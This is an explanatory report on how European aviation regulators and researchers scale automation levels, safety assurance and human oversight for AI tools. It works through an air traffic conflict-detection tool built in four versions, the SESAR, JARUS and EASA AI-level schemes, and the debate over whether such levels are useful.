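# Matching automation to risk in AI-enabled aviation: automation levels, safety assurance and human oversight

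## Automation, risk and human oversight in aviation

Aircraft have carried automatic controls since Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic autopilot near Paris in 1914. Autopilots now fly most of a long airline flight, and computers on the ground warn air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. Designers want to add artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software that learns from data. Authorities such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the EU's aviation safety rules and certifies aircraft, must therefore decide how much an AI system may do by itself, how much evidence of safety it needs, and whether the people who work with it can still oversee it.

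A tool for air traffic controllers makes the problem concrete. Controllers keep aircraft apart, in most en-route airspace by at least 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The tool predicts the path of each aircraft over the next several minutes and searches for pairs that will break this minimum, which controllers call a conflict. Designers could build it in four versions:

1. The tool highlights the two aircraft on the radar display, and the controller works out what to do.
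2. It also proposes a solution, say a 15-degree right turn for one aircraft. Nothing happens until the controller accepts.
3. It sends the turn to the aircraft by data link while the controller watches and can countermand it.
4. It resolves conflicts alone. The controller may be busy with something else and gets a call only when the tool finds no solution.

All four versions could use the same prediction software. They differ in the tool's authority, meaning its ability to make a decision without the other party's approval. That authority ranges from none in version 1 to nearly all in version 4.

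The severity of an error is separate from the level of automation. A missed conflict can end in a mid-air collision in version 1 as well as in version 4. Even a modest display aid can contribute to a disaster, particularly if controllers have come to rely on it and no longer search for conflicts themselves. By contrast, errors by a tool with full authority to adjust cruising speeds within safe limits to save fuel would waste fuel but do little other harm.

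Whether a person can catch the error depends largely on how much time they have. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute. If version 3 turns one aircraft into the path of another that is 20 nautical miles away, the two lose their 5-mile separation after one minute. In that minute the controller has to notice the mistake, find another solution and send it to a pilot, who then has to fly it. In version 2 the same bad turn stays on the screen until the controller approves it. This helps only if the controller examines the proposal, and someone who accepts every proposal within a second or two is not really overseeing the tool.

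In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs a workable role, which EASA says includes training, responsibility, alerts and the means to override the system and recover.

Product descriptions tend to address only who has authority over decisions. In September 2026 AVweb reported on FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information and compare options. Kairós said that the pilot remains the decision-maker, which places the system close to version 2. That statement leaves open whether a pilot who is short of time would notice if the system left out the best option.

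### Severity, probability and assurance levels

Aviation had a method for grading harm long before AI. Engineers ask what would happen if each aircraft function stopped working or gave a wrong output, and assign the effect to a severity class. Failures with worse effects must be rarer. For large aeroplanes, the usual probability figures come from AMC 25.1309, the guidance that accompanies EASA's certification specifications.

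| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | May exceed 10⁻⁵ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; possible injuries | At most about 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; a crew too burdened to do its tasks reliably; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | At most about 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) | B |
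| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | At most about 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) | A |

The figure of one in a billion comes from a short calculation. The historical record showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of those accidents. A new design should do no worse, which gives all its systems together an allowance of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The writers of the guidance then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them:

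$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

They described the figure of one hundred as an arbitrary assumption, so the target is best read as a sensible order of magnitude. A further rule is that no single failure may have a catastrophic result, whatever its calculated probability.

These definitions already take the crew into account. A failure can be classed as major because it makes the crew work much harder, and as hazardous because the crew may no longer do its job accurately or completely. Engineers therefore have to make an assumption about what people can cope with before they can classify a failure, as they did before the systems contained AI.

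Failure probabilities work well for parts that wear out, because a manufacturer can count how often a pump fails and fit a second one if the rate is too high. Software instead fails when a situation triggers a design error, and testing cannot show that such failures are rare enough for the catastrophic class. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is more than 300,000 years.

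The aviation industry assigns each component an assurance level, which sets how rigorously it must be developed and checked. The level depends on how severe the effects of the component's failure would be. For aircraft, this is the development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A for catastrophic effects to D for minor ones, with E for functions that have no effect on safety. DO-178C, the standard that most manufacturers follow for airborne software, sets 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A, and requires independent checks on more of them at the higher levels. Level A reflects a judgement that work this rigorous leaves few enough errors. Nobody has confirmed by measurement that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

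Air traffic software has a similar scale, the software assurance level (SWAL), which runs from 1, the most demanding, to 4 in one widely used European standard. The controller's conflict tool would fall under this kind of scheme. An air traffic service provider cannot simply apply the table's figures to a tool on the ground, because they are for aeroplanes and the immediate harm from a ground tool is a loss of separation.

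### What machine learning changes

All this assumes that someone can write down what the software should do and check that it does so. Conventional automation fits that assumption well. An autopilot that holds altitude measures how far the aircraft has strayed and moves the controls according to a formula whose values engineers chose. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, also follows explicit rules. Roughly, it calculates the time until another aircraft is closest by dividing the distance between the two by the rate at which that distance is shrinking. If the time falls below a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, and the vertical gap is also too small, TCAS instructs the pilots to climb or descend.

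A checker can take that rule, find the code that implements it, and test that code with both conditions true and then with each one false in turn. At level A, the developer must use such tests to show that every condition can change the outcome by itself.

A machine-learning component gets its behaviour from data instead. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* includes a worked example on predicting climb and descent rates for air traffic control. The conflict tool would need these predictions to calculate when a climbing aircraft will reach another's altitude. The conventional method uses equations for aircraft performance. With machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model, often many thousands of them, until its predictions closely match records of past flights, so no engineer writes a rule that links a heavy aircraft on a hot day to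 a particular rate of climb. The developers then test the model on flights that they held back from training.

A requirement for a neural network can specify how large its errors may be and how often they may occur, but it cannot list the right answer for every situation, because with such a list there would be no need to train a model. The usual code checks are also much less useful. The program that runs a neural network consists largely of multiplications and additions, so a few test flights can run nearly every line of it and still reveal little about the answers it will give on other flights.

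EASA described the difficulty similarly in its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities. In a conventional project, engineers break a requirement for the whole system down into requirements for its parts until they reach the code, but it may not be possible to describe a learned component's behaviour fully in this way. The behaviour also depends on the data and the learning process that produced it, and it may change with the operating context, the quality of the data or the model itself. For example, if the training records contain very few climbs by aircraft with a new type of engine, the predictor will still return a climb rate for such an aircraft, and the number may carry no sign that it is little better than a guess. In version 1 of the conflict tool, two conflicting aircraft might then never light up on the display. Evidence about a learned component therefore counts only within a declared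 operational domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work.

The contrast between conventional software and learned components has limits. Conventional software also fails, often because someone wrote the wrong requirement, though engineers can then usually find the faulty rule and correct it. If developers freeze a learned model after training, the same input will normally give the same output every time, but they have no way to know all the outputs in advance.

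AI is also broader than machine learning. It includes systems that draw conclusions from rules and facts written by people, and these systems are easier to inspect. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), learning systems dominated the applications that industry brought to the agency, but some applicants were moving towards this older, knowledge-based kind because of aviation's safety standards.

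Machine learning makes both safety assurance and human oversight harder. EASA lists limits on human comprehension among its main challenges, along with unintended behaviour and managing authority shared by people and machines. A controller who cannot tell why a tool proposed a turn has less information for judging the proposal, and may trust the tool too much or too little.

The evidence an AI component needs therefore depends on more than severity. EASA holds that the effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system, and it applies this principle to AI-based tools that approved organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone verifies its output fully and independently. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A controller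 who glances at a proposed turn in heavy traffic would not be verifying it fully and independently.

### The European documents and their legal force

EASA began its work on AI with an internal task force in October 2018 and published its first AI roadmap in February 2020. Four later documents matter most for the current state of the rules, but none was generally binding as of September 2026.

Roadmap 2.0 (May 2023) is a plan of action, and its disclaimer says it is for information only. It describes the concept papers through which EASA develops its technical expectations. The current paper, Issue 02, contains the climb-rate example. EASA published it on 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). It covers machine-learning systems that assist a person (Level 1 on EASA's AI scale) or work with one (Level 2). Its foreword states that it is not yet definitive or detailed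 guidance.

EASA's concept papers are not generally binding, but a manufacturer may have to satisfy parts of one for a particular project. When an aircraft has a novel feature that existing specifications do not cover, EASA can impose a special condition, an extra requirement that the applicant must meet for that product. According to the 2023 roadmap, EASA was already applying its first two concept papers, the 2021 paper on assistance systems and the consultation draft of Issue 02, in this way.

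Formal rulemaking started later. Under its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA is to build a general framework based on Issue 02 and then adapt the rules of each aviation domain to it. The list of texts to amend has seventeen entries, including the regulations on air traffic services and controller licensing. On 10 November 2025, EASA published the first result, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's general AI Act. According to AVweb, the proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of 10 September.

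The newest document is the draft Issue 03 of the concept paper, dated 3 June 2026, on which EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August. The draft adds further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It also explores advanced automation, where the end user (the pilot, controller or other person who works with the system) may be remote or absent. Version 4 of the conflict tool comes closest to this category, so the only European text that addresses such a tool in any detail is a draft of non-binding guidance.

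A second EASA proposal is meant to apply the general framework to the rules for individual domains. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that EASA would issue it in 2026. EASA had not done so by 10 September 2026.

Until these texts become law, an AI system must satisfy the ordinary aviation rules, which apply to any technology. The builder of an airborne system must show that the system's failures are rare enough for their severity, and an air traffic service provider must assess the safety of a new tool before using it. In the meantime, EASA offers Issue 02 to help applicants prepare for approval.

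## Scales for describing how much is automated

The four versions of the conflict tool form a rough scale, from highlighting two aircraft to resolving conflicts alone. Formal scales of this kind go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms. Divers were nearing the limit of safe depth, and no computer of the time could handle an unfamiliar job on the seabed by itself, so people and computers had to split the work. In a system then under development at MIT, an operator could teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt, let the computer run the routine, and take over at any moment.

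Sheridan and Verplank divided the range between manual and automatic work into ten steps. Most people now know the steps in the shorter wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave them. In outline:

1. The computer gives no help. The human decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
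3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

The biggest change for the end user comes between steps 5 and 6. If a distracted controller does nothing, the turn doesn't happen at step 5 but goes ahead at step 6. Steps 7 to 9 differ only in what the human is told afterwards, so the scale mixes who decides with who is told.

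### Rating four functions separately

The ten steps mostly describe decisions and actions. They leave out the earlier work of gathering and interpreting information, which machines also do. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore proposed four separate ratings, each running from low to high:

- **Acquiring information:** for example, collecting radar data and filtering what appears on the display.
- **Analysing it:** predicting each aircraft's path and finding the pairs that will come too close.
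- **Deciding:** choosing a turn, a climb or no action.
- **Acting:** sending the instruction to the aircraft.

Version 1 of the conflict tool only highlights aircraft and offers no options, so the ten-step scale puts it at step 1, the same as a plain radar screen. Yet a controller may rely on it entirely to find conflicts. With four separate ratings, the tool scores high for analysis and zero for deciding and acting, so an assessor knows to ask about missed conflicts.

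Two tools can also share a higher step on the scale and differ only in their rating for acquiring information. Suppose both propose a turn and send it once the controller approves, which is step 5. One shows all the traffic, while the other hides aircraft that it calculates to be irrelevant. If the second tool wrongly hides an aircraft in the path of the proposed turn, the controller has little chance of spotting the mistake before approving the turn.

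The 2000 paper also gave designers a procedure, which was an early attempt to tie the permitted level of automation to the possible harm. Designers choose a provisional level for each function, then assess how it would affect the human's workload, situation awareness (the grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), skills and tendency to trust the machine too much. They then adjust the levels according to the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. For air traffic control, the paper supported high automation of information acquisition and analysis if the system proved reliable. For risky decisions, it recommended that the system do no more than suggest an action for the controller to carry out.

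### Scales made for aviation

SESAR, the EU's programme for modernising air traffic management, turned the four functions into a detailed taxonomy. *Guidance Material for HP Automation Support* (Save, Tomasello and colleagues, 2012), where HP stands for human performance, catalogued real automated functions on the ground and in the cockpit. Luca Save and Beatrice Feuerberg presented the taxonomy in a paper the same year, drawing on 26 examples of such functions. The taxonomy gives each function a letter and each level a number. At level 0 the person has no technical help, and at level 1 they have a simple aid such as a paper strip with flight details. Automation starts at level 2 and runs up to level 5 for acquiring and for analysing information, 6 for deciding and 8 for acting.

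The extra levels capture differences that the ten steps miss. At C2, the system proposes one or more solutions, but the controller may choose one it did not propose. At C3, the controller can only pick from the system's proposals or ask for new ones. Version 2 of the conflict tool could be built either way. Save and Feuerberg also held that a level always applies to a particular function, so a system has no overall level.

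The HARVIS project adapted this taxonomy for AI in the cockpit. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, HARVIS studied how a digital assistant could support a single pilot's decisions in complex situations. A hypothetical assistant might gather weather, fuel and runway data and rank the airports to which an aircraft could divert. It would score high for acquiring and analysing information, in the middle for deciding, and zero for acting, because the pilot flies the aircraft. A lone pilot has no colleague to check the ranking, so an error in the analysis could do harm even though the assistant doesn't control the aircraft.

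European planners now use a simpler scale. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), which directs investment in air traffic management (ATM), combines the four functions into five levels:

- **Level 0, low automation:** the system gathers and analyses information, and the human takes every decision.
- **Level 1, decision support:** the system offers several options or shows the range of workable solutions.
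- **Level 2, resolution support:** the system proposes the best solution, and carries it out after the human validates it or substitutes another.
- **Level 3, conditional automation:** the system chooses and acts while the human supervises and can override.
- **Level 4, confined automation:** the system acts silently within a predefined scope and asks the human to supervise when it is outside that scope. Any human intervention returns it to Level 3.

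The human has full authority up to Level 2, partial authority at Level 3 and limited authority at Level 4. For systems that use AI, the plan pairs each level with one of EASA's AI levels. European air traffic management is to work at Level 0 in 2030, Level 2 in 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, Level 4 in 2045, which is an ambitious target.

The plan is inconsistent about the human's job at Level 4. In its definition of the level, supervision starts when the system prompts the human. In its description of human roles, which also appears in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, the system works "under the supervision of the human" throughout. An air traffic service provider would need to know which version applies before deciding whether a controller at Level 4 could do other work. Comparisons between editions also need care, because the 2020 plan had a Level 5, full automation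 without human involvement, which the current scale lacks.

For drones, JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, has six levels. Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues (2023), in *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations*, defined them as part of a framework for judging how automation affects safety (UAS means unmanned aircraft system). EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, a summary of the framework, uses control of airspeed as an example:

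- **Level 0, manual:** the pilot sets the throttle without any measurement of airspeed.
- **Level 1, assisted:** the system displays the airspeed and its limits.
- **Level 2, task reduction:** the pilot commands a speed and the machine adjusts the throttle.
- **Level 3, supervised:** the machine chooses the speed while the pilot watches.
- **Level 4, management by exception:** the machine chooses the speed and alerts the pilot if it breaches a preset limit.
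- **Level 5, full automation:** nobody expects the pilot to monitor the speed or intervene.

Each JARUS level applies to a single function within its operational domain. In a drone's "follow-me" mode, for instance, detecting the person, controlling the flight and avoiding obstacles can each have a different level, and the mode as a whole can have yet another.

### The conflict tool on each scale

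The table below applies each scheme's definitions to the conflict tool. It assumes that in version 2 the tool itself sends the turn once the controller accepts it. The JARUS row is an analogy, since those levels were written for drones.

| Scale | Version 1: highlights the conflict | Version 2: proposes a turn, sends it if approved | Version 3: sends the turn, controller can countermand | Version 4: works alone, calls if it finds no solution |
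|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1–10 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues: acquire / analyse / decide / act | High / high / none / none | High / high / medium / high | High / high / high / high | High / high / very high / high |
| SESAR taxonomy, deciding only, C0–C6 | C0 | C2 or C3 | C4 | C5 |
| SESAR Joint Undertaking, Master Plan, 0–4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bloch-Hansen and colleagues for JARUS, 0–5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

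The scales put the four versions in the same order, but the same number can mean different things on different scales. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, level 4 means that the machine only makes a suggestion, while on the JARUS scale it means that nobody has to watch the machine. Version 1 is at the bottom of most of the scales, but JARUS places it above manual work because it gives the person information.

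Small design choices can also move a tool between levels. If the controller in version 2 had to read the approved turn over the radio, the tool would drop to step 4 on the oldest scale. It would then fit neither Level 1 of the Master Plan, where the system offers a range of options, nor Level 2, where the system carries out the solution. Version 4 fits the plan's Level 4 only loosely. The plan requires the tool to call the controller when it is outside its scope, but version 4 calls when it finds no solution. Outside its scope, a learned model may well produce a confident but poor solution, so the tool would not call.

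The two scales differ more on automation that acts without deciding. When a pilot selects a speed and the machine holds it, JARUS assigns Level 2. The Master Plan's definitions would put this arrangement at Level 0, since the human makes every decision and the machine only helps carry it out. JARUS Level 2 therefore covers both a machine that proposes nothing and, by analogy, one that proposes a complete solution. A regulator who copied requirements between the scales by level number would ask for the wrong evidence. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) similarly warns that levels from other industries, such as cars, are not considered directly transferable to vessels.

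### The case against levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a 2012 review of military autonomy by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended abandoning levels altogether. The board objected that levels suggest autonomy comes in separate steps, each harder to build than the last, with the whole vehicle at one step at a time. It also objected that levels draw attention to the computer when designers should be studying how the computer and its operator work together. It proposed that designers instead record which mental tasks the person does and which the machine does, how this division changes during a mission and between ranks of command, and the trade-offs of each choice.

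Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues took the argument further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) by distinguishing between autonomy as the ability to do a task without help and autonomy as the freedom to do it without permission. A tool for resolving conflicts between aircraft may be able to resolve most of them but lack permission, or it may have permission in situations that it handles badly. Describing the tool with a single automation level can hide the second case, which is more dangerous.

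They also argued that levels leave out interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other. In version 3, the controller must know which aircraft the tool is handling, and the tool must receive any instruction the controller gives by voice. Otherwise, the two could send the same aircraft conflicting instructions, and the numbers in the table would not show that this exchange was missing.

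The third difficulty is that how much a tool automates in practice depends on context. A controller with five aircraft may study each turn proposed by version 2, while a colleague with twenty-five may accept them almost automatically. The tool's nominal level is the same in both cases, but in the busy sector it is in practice making the decisions. The Master Plan partly allows for such changes, since a Level 4 system reverts to Level 3 when a person intervenes. But its timetable still progresses from Level 0 to Level 4, much like the roadmaps that Bradshaw and colleagues criticised.

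Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defended the concept of levels of automation in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018). Designers must decide which tasks to automate, and a taxonomy makes that choice explicit. In her model of how people oversee automation, the level is one of several design choices, along with whether the division of work changes during operation and how finely the person can direct the machine. Including these other choices answers the criticism that levels must ignore everything else, but it also means that a level alone does not fully describe a system.

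David Kaber, who had developed a ten-level taxonomy with Endsley, defended levels with more reservations. He wanted researchers to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face, and he accepted that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning, two critics of the levels models, agreed with much of this in their reply, including his view that the models' predictions often don't match real-life observations. By then the two sides were fairly close on the evidence, which comes from experiments on how people perform at different levels. They differed more on whether to repair the models or replace them.

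Other researchers have tried to supplement levels of automation. *Beyond Levels of Automation* offers designers questions drawn from systems for planning and scheduling military airlifts. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) combines levels with team design patterns, reusable descriptions of how people and machines divide and hand over work.

### What a scale can do for a regulator

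The critics have the stronger argument against using levels to design a system or to predict how well people will work with it. Regulators have a more modest use for levels, which is to determine which questions an applicant must answer. Rules have to apply to categories, and the categories don't need to predict performance to serve this purpose.

Two boundaries matter most for that purpose, and the scales in the table broadly agree on their order. The first is between versions 2 and 3, where the system begins to act without approval. From there on, the applicant must show that the end user will notice a bad action and can reverse it in time. The second is between versions 3 and 4, where the end user no longer has to watch continuously, so the applicant must show that the system will detect when it needs help and that a person who was doing something else can understand the situation quickly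 enough. Finer distinctions, such as whether a tool offers one solution or three, matter to designers but are a weak basis for separate rules.

An automation level does not measure the harm an error could do. The harmless fuel-saving tool described earlier could operate at Level 4, well above the highlighting aid at Level 0. A level also does not determine who is legally responsible. A JARUS white paper on automating the airspace does not address liability and legal authority because they depend on local legal systems and customs.

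A level also cannot show how much automation a task needs. At a National Academies workshop on integrating drones into US airspace, steering committee member Ellen Bass said that a method was urgently needed for setting minimum automation requirements and evaluating how they are put into practice. In September 2025, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, proposed four task-based categories that group the requirements for the automation with those for the pilot.

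The *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel (RPASP) Working Paper* recommends describing automation by the specific system, the task and the context in which it works, although its working group still planned to develop a taxonomy of levels. The two approaches are compatible if the level is one entry in a longer description. For version 3 of the conflict tool, that description might be that the tool chooses and sends turns under supervision, only in en-route airspace and only for aircraft with a working data link; that the controller can see every aircraft the tool is handling; and that at least two minutes remain to countermand any turn. An assessor can test each of these statements but could test almost nothing if given only "Level 3".

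## How the European regulator assigns an AI level

EASA's procedure also treats the AI level as one part of a longer description of the system. Issue 02 of its concept paper first sets the applicant, typically a manufacturer or an air traffic service provider, six objectives for describing the system and the people who use it. The applicant then makes the first judgement of its own product's AI level and justifies it.

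### Describing the system first

Version 3 of the conflict tool, which sends turns to aircraft while the controller watches, shows what the six objectives involve.

The applicant starts by listing the end users, with each one's role, responsibilities, and expected training and skills. The controller clearly belongs on the list, but it is less clear whether pilots do, because they receive the tool's turns but do not operate it. For each end user, the applicant also states the degree of teaming with the system: none, cooperation or collaboration. This partly indicates the AI level in advance, since cooperation and collaboration are EASA's names for Levels 2A and 2B.

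Next, the applicant identifies each end user's goals and high-level tasks. A goal is the purpose of the joint work, such as keeping aircraft apart. A high-level task is a group of smaller tasks that serves the goal, described at the highest level at which the person and the system interact. Resolving a conflict between two aircraft would be a high-level task, but predicting one aircraft's climb rate would be too narrow because the controller never deals with that step separately.

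The applicant then decides what counts as the system, which depends on the domain. For airborne equipment, a system is usually a set of related items arranged to perform a function. Under the EU regulation on air traffic services, the functional system also includes procedures and people, so the controller is part of it along with the tool.

The fourth objective is the concept of operations, a detailed account of how people will use the system. It divides the high-level tasks into smaller ones, allocates these between the end user and the system, and defines the operational domain. The limits of that domain may depend on one another. For example, the tool might handle thirty aircraft in clear weather but only twenty when storms force them off their routes. The account also includes scenarios written from the end user's point of view, some of which must cover degraded operation, such as a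 data link that fails after the tool has turned one aircraft but not the other.

For the fifth objective, the applicant documents how it collected end users' input and used it in development. EASA expects end-user representatives to take part from planning to approval.

Finally, the applicant breaks down the system's functions and assigns each piece to a component. This shows which components contain machine learning. In the conflict tool, a learned model might predict flight paths while ordinary code searches them for conflicts.

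### The six levels

EASA started from the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues and added HARVIS's distinction between supporting a person in a function and performing it automatically. It then divided automatic functions by how much control the end user keeps. The examples in the table come from EASA's explanation of the boundaries.

| AI level | What the system does | End user's authority | Example |
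|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the person in acquiring or analysing information | Full | Sorting information or predicting a value |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports the person's decision | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action | Full | Automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action | Partial | Virtual co-pilot |
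| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action | Limited, upon alerting | Drone fleet whose operator steps in on an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action | None, as there is no end user | None given |

Four words in the table have special meanings:

- "Directed" means that the end user can actively monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
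- "Supervised" means that the end user can still monitor the tasks and intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions and carries out some actions fairly independently. The two maintain a shared awareness of the situation.
- "Safeguarded" means that the end user oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions to keep it safe and secure. The end user may then regain partial or full authority, depending on the concept of operations and on events.
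- "Non-supervised" means that no end user takes part, so nobody can override the system.

The end user has full authority at Level 2A even though the system acts automatically, because EASA defines each degree of authority by what the person is able to do. A pilot who could check every decision has full authority whether or not they actually do so, so the applicant needs separate evidence that people make these checks in time.

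The levels also affect accountability. EASA considers current arrangements adequate for Levels 1 and 2, where the end user remains accountable for the operation. At Level 3 the system has full authority to make and carry out decisions, and EASA says guidance for that level must consider how this transfer of authority affects accountability.

### From suggestion to automatic action

A system is Level 1B rather than 1A if it supports a choice between courses of action. Filtering, sorting, combining and predicting information are all Level 1A functions. A system that presents options is Level 1B, even if it shows only some of the possibilities. The choice can be as small as accepting a suggested radio frequency or typing in a different one. Level 1B therefore covers three steps of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, from offering a full set of options to making a single suggestion.

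At Level 2A, the system carries out actions itself. EASA includes both systems that execute a person's decisions, such as an assistant that configures the aircraft for an approach, and systems that also make the decisions. For example, an automatic landing system may choose whether to land or go around when it reaches decision height, the point by which a pilot who cannot see the runway must break off the approach. The pilot monitors the system and can go around even if it has chosen to land.

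By these definitions, version 1 of the conflict tool is Level 1A, because it only highlights aircraft. Version 2 is Level 2A if it sends the turn after the controller approves it. It would be Level 1B if the controller had to read the turn over the radio.

### Cooperation and collaboration

At level 2A, called cooperation, the system helps the end user achieve their own goal. It follows a division of tasks that the designers set beforehand and informs the user about its decisions and actions. Cooperation does not require shared situation awareness, and communication is not essential. At level 2B, called collaboration, the user and the system pursue a shared goal and can change the strategy and the division of tasks as events unfold, so communication becomes essential. EASA uses the term "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading, but acknowledges that a machine has only a representation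 of the situation.

EASA uses "allocation scheme" for all the tasks that either the human or the system could take on, and "allocation pattern" for the tasks the system has at a given moment. For a system that manages altitude, the scheme might include the flaps, the thrust and the autopilot's reference altitude, but nothing unrelated to altitude. The pattern might include only speed in cruise, but also the flaps, the ailerons and the aircraft's attitude in the initial climb.

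At levels 2A and 2B, the scheme is fixed, but the pattern is predefined at 2A and dynamic at 2B. A predefined pattern can presumably still vary between cruise and climb if the designers specified the change in advance. A dynamic pattern lets the pilot and the system agree on a new division of tasks during the flight, for example when a pilot dealing with a sick passenger wants the system to take over one of the pilot's usual tasks.

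Only one party, the end user or the AI system, can be assigned a task at a time, although the task can later pass to the other. In EASA's example of collaboration, the pilot and the system share the goal of managing the flight profile. During the descent, the system controls speed with the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim and does not interfere with the throttle. EASA also requires that the end user be able to intervene in every action at Level 2, so the pilot must still be able to take over the throttle when something goes wrong.

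The virtual co-pilot is a fuller example of collaboration. It would fly with a reduced crew, share tasks and goals with the human pilot, and use natural language to discuss changes of plan. A landing assistant that took spoken commands but never adjusted the division of tasks would still be at level 2A, because speech alone does not make a system collaborative.

### When the person steps in only on an alert

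The end user must be able to intervene in every decision or action at Level 2B, but can override the system at Level 3A only where safety requires it. EASA's example of Level 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. Version 4 of the conflict tool, which works alone and calls the controller when it finds no solution, fits Level 3A best.

Issue 02 separates levels 3A and 3B only by whether an end user is involved, and EASA left that boundary to be refined later. It is therefore unclear which level applies when an end user is involved but cannot override anything, because the definition of 3A assumes an end user who can act and that of 3B assumes there is none.

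### Rules for hard cases

When a system's functions fall under different AI levels, EASA requires the applicant to use the highest level that the system reaches at its full capability. For example, a tool that highlights most conflicts between aircraft but resolves a few by itself gets the level for automatic resolution, even if it rarely resolves one.

EASA tells applicants not to split a system into small functions when assigning a level, because functions that the end user was never meant to supervise can make the level too high. For example, the conflict tool may discard false radar echoes without telling anyone. Viewed alone, that function decides and acts without supervision and resembles Level 3B, although the whole tool may only highlight aircraft. The applicant instead classifies the high-level tasks that the end user performs with the system. This leaves out tasks that the end user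 does alone and tasks that belong to systems or subsystems without machine learning.

An applicant could also abuse this rule by describing a significant automatic decision as an internal detail. For instance, the developer of a tool that hides supposedly irrelevant aircraft might describe this as display filtering. The applicant's wording of the concept of operations determines whether the filtering belongs to the high-level task, so an authority has to examine that document before it accepts the level.

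The AI level also stays fixed when operation varies, for example if a service provider switches off automatic sending at busy times or a fault reduces the tool to highlighting aircraft. The levels in the European ATM Master Plan, by contrast, can change during operation. EASA uses the AI level to determine which development objectives apply, and those objectives have to cover everything the system may do in service.

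If the applicant remains in doubt after all this, EASA says to assume the higher level.

### The rules applied to real projects

The simplest case is EASA's worked example on predicting climb and descent rates. If the controller sees only the improved prediction, the system meets the definition of Level 1A, which explicitly covers prediction. The same model inside version 2 of the conflict tool would be part of a Level 2A system. The level depends on the system and the tasks around the model, so a supplier cannot sell a model with a permanent AI level.

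EASA's published use cases also include a visual landing guidance system, on which it worked with Daedalean. If a neural network finds the runway in a camera image and the cockpit display shows the pilot where the aircraft is relative to the approach path, the system would be Level 1A. If the same output also guides a conventional autopilot through the landing, one applicant might still classify the system as 1A, arguing that the network only analyses information and that the autopilot contains no machine learning. Another would classify it as 2A, arguing that the whole system lands the aircraft while the pilot watches.

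The wording of Issue 02 gives some support to both answers. EASA excludes tasks that belong to subsystems without machine learning, but it also defines an AI-based system as one that may contain conventional subsystems. Level 2A is the better answer because the pilot's high-level task has changed from flying an approach to overseeing one, and the rule on doubt also supports it.

A third use case, which EASA developed with Boeing, is an automatic taxi system. The system meets the definition of 2A if the crew enters the route the controller has cleared and the system steers and brakes, with the pilots able to take over at any time. It would move towards 2B if the crew and the system could reassign tasks on the way to the runway, perhaps to let the crew finish a checklist.

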